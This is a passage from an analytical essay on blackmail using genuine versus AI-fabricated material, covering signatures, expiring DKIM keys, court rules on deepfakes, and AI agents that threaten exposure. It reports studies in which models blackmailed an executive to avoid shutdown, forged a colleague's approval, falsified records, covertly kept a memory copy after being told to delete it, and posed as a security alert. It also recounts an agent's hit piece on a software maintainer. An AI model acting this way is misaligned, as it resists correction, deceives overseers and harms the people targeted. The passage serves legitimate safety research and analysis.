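Widespread signing strengthens blackmail based on genuine recordings and weakens blackmail based on fakes. In the earlier comparison of threats, a target facing a sceptical audience (q = 0.6) would pay up to 25.6 to suppress a genuine recording. If a valid signature raises q to 0.99, that maximum rises to 39.6. For an unsigned fake, the maximum falls from 14.8 to 5.8 if the audience expects signatures and q drops to 0.05.

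Sexual images are again an exception. If a disbelieved image still does the target a harm of 50, the same fall in q reduces what she would pay over a fake from 26 to 21. Provenance records would therefore help a schoolgirl threatened with a fake sexual image much less than a minister accused of taking a bribe.

Signing photographs could make some teenagers more vulnerable to blackmail. If a boy's phone signs every photograph automatically, any picture he sends a blackmailer would come with proof that it is genuine. Apps that remove the signature when people send images protect him, though they weren't designed to, but they also destroy evidence that a journalist might need. Phones could leave photographs unsigned unless the owner chooses otherwise, but few people know when they take a picture whether they will later want to prove it is genuine or deny it.

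### E-mail signatures that expire

*KeyForge* (2021), by the cryptographers Michael Specter, Sunoo Park and Matthew Green, aims to restore people's ability to deny that stolen e-mails are genuine. They name blackmail as one of the harms that DKIM signatures make worse. They note that a mail server needs the signature only briefly, to check a message when it arrives. After that, the signature is mainly useful to people who want to prove to others what the message said.

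Specter, Park and Green propose that the sending server use a different key for each short period, such as 15 minutes, and later publish the information needed to recreate it. After that, anyone can forge a valid signature for a message from that period, so a signature on an old e-mail no longer proves that it is genuine. The server derives the keys from one another in a tree, so it can publish one key for a whole month, from which anyone can calculate the thousands of keys beneath it. They found that their signatures needed 42% less bandwidth per message than the usual RSA ones.

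Green proposed a simpler version in 2020, when he urged Google to change its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old secret ones. Mail providers could do this without waiting for a new standard.

If the target's audience has only the stolen file, expiry could bring q back down from 0.99 to something like 0.6 and cut the value of the threat by about a third. It would do less against a thief who reads the mailbox continuously, because he could deposit a copy of each message with a trusted timestamping service before the key became public, and later show that the signature existed when only the server could have made it. Investigators could still ask the mail provider for its logs, or ask the recipient what the message said.

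The same protection also covers people who have something to answer for. Under KeyForge, Graham could not have refuted Brazile's suggestion by checking a signature. Journalists would have to rely on other evidence, as they did for letters. This drawback seems acceptable if most stolen mailboxes belong to private people, but nobody has counted how often DKIM signatures have exposed lies and how often they have strengthened threats.

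### The claim of fakery in court

American courts require little proof that a recording is genuine before admitting it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party introducing the recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is often enough. The jury then decides whether to believe the recording.

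Judges have so far been unreceptive to vague claims that recordings are fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were authentic, arguing that he is famous and often the subject of deepfakes. The California judge called the argument deeply troubling and ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about what he had said. An accused politician can make the same claim to voters without being questioned under oath.

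Litigants have also submitted fabricated recordings in court. In September 2025, another Californian judge, Victoria Kolakowski, dismissed a housing lawsuit after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. A person who uses a fake in court risks losing the whole case, so a blackmailer's threat to submit one there should frighten a target less than a threat to post it online.

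The federal committee on evidence rules has worked on two changes. One is proposed Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would require machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standard for expert witnesses. It covers evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a software analysis, so it does not address disputed deepfakes. Under the normal timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

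A draft Rule 901(c) addresses deepfakes. Someone who calls an item an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is one. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The committee kept this draft in reserve instead of publishing it in 2025, partly because few such disputes had reached the courts.

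According to Dashti, no chamber of the International Criminal Court has yet decided a fully developed objection that a recording was faked with AI. Dashti proposes a procedure for doing so. The party offering the recording would first explain where it came from and how investigators preserved it. An opponent who suspects AI would then have to give a concrete reason, such as a missing original, inconsistent metadata or a detector alert about a particular face. Saying that deepfakes exist would not be enough. If the reason is good enough, the judges would choose a response in proportion to the doubt and the importance of the recording. They could order disclosure or an expert report, give the recording less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

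The court's statute, however, forbids placing any burden of rebuttal on the accused. Dashti answers that a defendant would have to explain the objection but not prove it, and compares this to the existing duty to give notice of an alibi. The required reason should also be easier to give when the prosecution holds the original file. This approach places a lighter burden on the objector than draft Rule 901(c), which requires evidence from the start. That leniency could help a guilty defendant who can afford an expert to find some oddity in a genuine file, but a strict rule could prevent an innocent defendant who can't afford an expert from challenging a fake.

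Authenticating a video can require the original device, platform records and specialists, while objecting to it takes one sentence. Dashti notes that even a failed objection can delay a trial and force the other side to pay for experts. A defendant may therefore benefit from calling genuine footage fake even if the judges never believe him.

An anonymous blackmailer would struggle with the first step of Dashti's procedure, because he can't say who made the recording without exposing himself or an accomplice. A file that simply appears online may be weak evidence, but it can still give police a reason to look for bank transfers, hotel records or witnesses. A court can convict on those without deciding whether the video was genuine.

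## AI systems that threaten exposure: tests and one incident

An AI agent that manages a company's e-mail can read many of the records, such as hotel bookings and private messages, that investigators look for when someone disputes a recording. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether models with that access would use it to threaten someone.

### The 2025 blackmail experiment

Each model played Alex, an agent that monitored the e-mail of a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. It could learn from the e-mails that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace it that day with a system that had different goals, and that Kyle, who was married, was having an affair. In an early demonstration, the evidence of the affair was a message from a woman called Jessica, who had found his blue tie under her bed.

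Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote to the executive that the board and others would receive documentation of his affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers, then repeated it without the conflict over goals. This time the models had no assigned goal, and the e-mails said the new system would have the same priorities as the old one. The table gives the share of runs in which each of five leading models attempted blackmail.

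| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |

When faced with both a planned replacement and a conflict over goals, GPT-4o attempted blackmail in 15% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in none. No model blackmailed anyone in control runs without either pressure. Adding instructions that forbade using personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

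Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 107 of 500 runs, it stated that the scenario was real, and it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of those. In 324 runs, it stated that it was in a test, and it attempted blackmail in 6.5% of those. Tests may therefore understate how often a model would attempt blackmail in real use. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what causes its behaviour, and whatever led Opus 4 to call the scenario real in some runs may also have made it more likely to attempt blackmail.

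### What the experiment did not test

Kyle's affair was real within the story, so no model had to invent one. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that found nothing damaging would make something up. Kyle would also have had little chance of dismissing the e-mails as forgeries, since they were in his own company's system.

No real person had to decide whether to give in, either. Anthropic counted the threats the models made but did not measure what the models gained from them. The results show that some models would make an exposure threat, but they do not test the reach and doubt hypotheses, which are about how targets and audiences respond.

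In a few runs, models exposed the affair without demanding anything. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once e-mailed Kyle's wife, posing as an automated security alert and citing a company policy it had invented, though it had not invented the affair. The e-mail used up its leverage over Kyle, but its written plan was to distract him from the shutdown by creating a crisis. Gemini 2.5 Flash once told all the employees about the affair.

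### Was blackmail the only way out?

Anthropic deliberately removed the alternatives to blackmail. The e-mails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Critics objected that a scenario like this practically leads a model to continue the story with blackmail.

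One critic objected that it was unclear what real situation the scenario was meant to represent, and wrote three versions that were more ordinary, in which the company was moving a product from Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, but it still resisted the change in about half of them and often told other employees about the affair. Its behaviour changed greatly again when the critic altered an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

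A member of the Anthropic team agreed that the scenario was unrealistic, but said it was meant to show that such behaviour could happen at all. The models had blackmailed someone without being told to, despite extensive training to be harmless, and he thought this failure was worth understanding even if they were treating the scenario as fiction. That is a good reason to run the experiment, but it also means that 96% is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail people in ordinary use.

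### Results for later models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later work on the problem. According to The Next Web (2026), the company trained its models on stories in which fictional AI characters face similar dilemmas, behave well and explain why. By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the evaluation.

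Other developers' results vary widely. In 2026, an independent replication tested 22 models from nine developers. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models attempted blackmail in at most 1% of runs, even when their instructions said that nobody would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. Adding a safety instruction lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate only to 64%, but lowered the related V4 Flash's rate from 95% to 10%.

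A score of zero is hard to interpret if the model detects that it is being tested. In the replication, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the internal activity representing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Awareness of the test therefore seems to explain some of the improvement, but 7% is still far below Opus 4's original rate.

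A model that behaves well in this scenario can still behave badly elsewhere. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It did so because of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, so the change is not evidence about blackmail in particular.

### Would a model invent the evidence?

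None of these experiments was designed to test whether a model would fabricate evidence against someone to threaten them. One of the critic's three versions came close because it left out the affair. The critic did not report that Opus 4 had invented an affair, although the model often made up technical details to argue that replacing it would be unsafe. That version was run about ten times, so even a fairly common behaviour might not have appeared.

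Lynch and colleagues found models that would do one part of this or the other. In one simulated case, a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to help win a board member's vote. When the user asked for confidential material about the board member, Gemini found a restricted personnel file on his undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. It then drafted a message that he would understand as a threat but that would look harmless to anyone else. The file was genuine in the simulation, and Gemini drafted the threat for a user who had asked for leverage.

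In another scenario, a company founder who had paid himself $35,000 wanted help hiding the payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered or created misleading company records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Sonnet 4.6 never. The falsified records were meant to protect the user rather than incriminate someone else.

The closest case to fabricated evidence against a person came from a simulated cybersecurity job. Gemini made unauthorised changes and falsely recorded that a colleague, Priya, had approved them. If others had believed the record, she could have taken the blame. But Gemini used the record to cover for its own actions and demanded nothing from her.

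Researchers could test whether a model would fabricate compromising material and use it for blackmail by giving the model a motive to threaten an executive and a mailbox with nothing damaging in it. They would need to include harmless ways for the model to pursue its goal, or critics could raise the same objection they made to the 2025 experiment.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its work. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up AI agents and leave them to act on the internet.

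The agent had proposed a minor speed improvement in response to a request labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib required that a human understand any new code, and he had prepared this task for beginners to learn from. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent researched his past contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite. He says it also attributed his decision to insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Like the Hatcher tape, the post mixed real and false material, but it was text that anyone could write.

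The agent published the attack without first threatening to, so this was not an exposure threat as defined here. Lynch and colleagues describe it as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. If so, it failed. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the computer used, so Shambaugh says they would not have accepted the code anyway. The agent apologised but left the post online.

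About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his account of events or the full discussion. His count is informal, and commenters are not a random sample of readers. But the pattern fits the earlier argument about corroboration, because readers who followed the full discussion could check what had happened.

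False information about the dispute also appeared outside the agent's post. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, then retracted the article.

### How independently did the agent act?

The person who set up the agent came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder reported that the operator apologised and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. By this account, the operator gave the agent little guidance beyond short messages, and told it to act more professionally after hearing of the criticism. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

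The operator published the file that described the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down if it was right, not to be offensive and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks used to get round a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added.

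Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. The agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found that it was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. But the operator could still have given it a short instruction. The operator was anonymous, could have invented the file, and released no complete record of the agent's instructions.

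The incident is good evidence that software can research a private individual and publish a damaging account of him with very little human effort. It does not prove that an AI agent decided on its own to attack someone. For a target, how little effort an attack takes may matter more than whether a human initiated it.

Shambaugh asked his readers how many people would send $10,000 in Bitcoin to keep an affair secret, and how many would pay to avoid a fake accusation. He imagined the accusation reaching the target's family with an incriminating AI-generated picture. His scenario is essentially the reach hypothesis, but he did not report any actual payments.

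He was also better prepared than most targets. He recognised at once that the author was an AI agent, so he did not fear a physical attack by an obsessive human. He could also spend hours that day writing his own account, which he thought had worked "for now".

### Private records and false corroboration

An AI system with access to someone's mailbox would often have no need to fabricate compromising material if that person had a secret. In the 2025 experiment, the e-mails contained both the accusation and the proof. Valid DKIM signatures would have made them even harder for Kyle to deny. The experiments show that several models would use such genuine material for blackmail.

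The same access could make a fabrication more convincing. In the earlier hotel example, finding a booking raised q from 0.53 to 0.93, because innocent people rarely have one. But if the blackmailer has built the accusation around a trip the target really took, the booking will exist whether or not she had an affair. An audience that doesn't realise this will still raise q to 0.93, and a search that should have protected the target will count against her. An audience that knows the blackmailer read her e-mail should give the booking no weight and keep q at 0.53.

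None of the tests described here shows a model doing this. The agent that attacked Shambaugh combined real contributions with invented details, but it used public information. Companies would also have some protection that families lack, because an administrator can check whether a supposed e-mail passed through the company's server.

### How many people an AI could threaten

Fabricated material is better suited to blackmailing many people at once, especially if software makes a different picture for each target. But software can also search many mailboxes for genuine secrets, which used to take people a long time.

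In the earlier illustrative figures, a genuine secret is worth up to 25.6 to a blackmailer when the audience is sceptical, while a fake that payment does little to suppress is worth 3.7. If a blackmailer could read everyone's e-mail and every target paid the maximum, genuine material would bring in more only if at least one mailbox in seven contained a secret. Probably few mailboxes contain anything as damaging as Kyle's did. In practice, a blackmailer could use whichever kind of material suited each target.

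An AI agent trying to avoid replacement has less reason to threaten many people than a human who uses AI to make money. The agent needs a concession from one of the few people who can stop the replacement, and threatening strangers can't make up for that person's refusal. The evidence for large campaigns comes from humans seeking money, while the agent MJ Rathbun is known to have attacked only one person.

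### Carrying out the threat, and keeping a promise

An AI agent with e-mail access can expose someone with almost no effort. In the 2025 scenario, it also had little to lose, because Kyle was about to shut it down anyway. Both facts make the threat more credible, whether the material is real or fake, though a released fake can still be disproved. The runs in which models wrote to Kyle's wife or colleagues show that some would expose a person, but nobody tested whether a model would do so after a target refused its demands. Human blackmailers may carry out their threats after a refusal. The Turkish entertainer Mehmet Ali Erbil refused to pay over AI-generated images and then faced attacks on his reputation, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Content Used to Blackmail Turkish Celebrity* (2026).

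Unlike most targets, however, an executive in Kyle's position can stop the blackmailer, for example by cutting off its e-mail access before it sends anything. Suppose the material is genuine, the audience is trusting, and the chance of release after payment is 10%. If he thinks there is a 90% chance of release if he refuses, the most he would give up under the payment formula is about 76. If he can reduce that chance to 15%, the figure falls to less than 5. Control over the agent's access can therefore matter more than whether the material is genuine.

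An AI agent's promise of silence is unreliable. According to its personality file, MJ Rathbun started each session afresh and relied on its files for memory, so a later session might have no record of an earlier promise. The operator could also switch models or edit the files. Lynch and colleagues report that, in a simulation based on the incident, Gemini copied its memory to a public site when it learned of a coming shutdown. When told to remove the copy, it made a secret one. This gives targets reason to doubt that payment would lead to deletion, although the copied memory was not compromising material.

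A target would pay less to an agent whose promises are hard to trust, whether the material is real or fake. The reduction is probably larger for fakes, because the agent could make them again. No experiment has measured this.

### No fear of arrest

Chinese police arrested 12 suspects over a scheme that used AI to fabricate negative stories about celebrities and television shows, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Blackmail Ring Uses Fake Content to Extort Chinese Entertainment Industry* (2026). If an AI program makes a threat on its own, police can't imprison it and may not be able to find the person who set it up. A commenter on Shambaugh's post argued that this person might not be guilty of blackmail, because the crime requires intent. That is a layperson's reading of the law, but an operator who asked only for help with software would at least be harder to convict than one who ordered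 a threat.

Fabricated material is riskier than real material for a human blackmailer who fears arrest, because innocent targets can go to the police more freely than guilty ones. An AI agent that faces no punishment does not have that reason to avoid fakes, so it is probably more likely to use them.

An AI system may respond to the prospect of getting caught. In the 2026 replication, GPT-4.1 attempted blackmail in 71% of runs when its instructions said a compliance team would review its actions. The rate was 24 percentage points higher when they said no human would see them. DeepSeek V3.2's rate barely changed. The mention of a compliance team may have worked as a cue to behave well, so GPT-4.1's result isn't clear evidence of deterrence. The replication also used a genuine secret, so it can't show whether monitoring would discourage fabrication more than it discourages blackmail with real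 material.

### Would anyone believe an AI?

People who know that an accusation comes from an AI agent trying to avoid a shutdown have reason to doubt it, because the agent has a motive to lie and can easily make fakes. This doubt weakens a fabricated accusation more than a genuine one, because a genuine one can lead people to independent evidence.

For example, suppose Kyle's wife thinks there is a 10% chance that he is having an affair, and gives the agent's message no weight. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example, her estimate rises to about 57% if she looks for a hotel booking and finds one, and falls to about 4% if she finds nothing. A source she doesn't trust can therefore still help her learn the truth if it tells her where to look. But an agent that has read her husband's e-mail could also direct her to an innocent booking, so she would need to ask what he was doing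 there.

Distrust of AI protects a target only if the audience knows that an AI is behind the accusation. Sonnet 3.6 pretended to be a routine security system when it wrote to Kyle's wife, and a file passed on by a friend may show no sign of its origin. Disclosing that the source is an AI doesn't always discredit it. Some readers took MJ Rathbun's side even though it presented itself as an AI agent, but they may have agreed with its argument about AI contributors without believing every factual claim. An experiment could show people the same accusation and vary only whether they are told that a human or an AI released it.

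The audience for an accusation may also include software. Shambaugh worried that an employer might one day ask a chatbot to assess his job application, and that the chatbot would find the agent's post and repeat its accusation. The employer would then see a summary from a familiar tool, perhaps without learning that the accusation came from an AI agent whose code Shambaugh had rejected.
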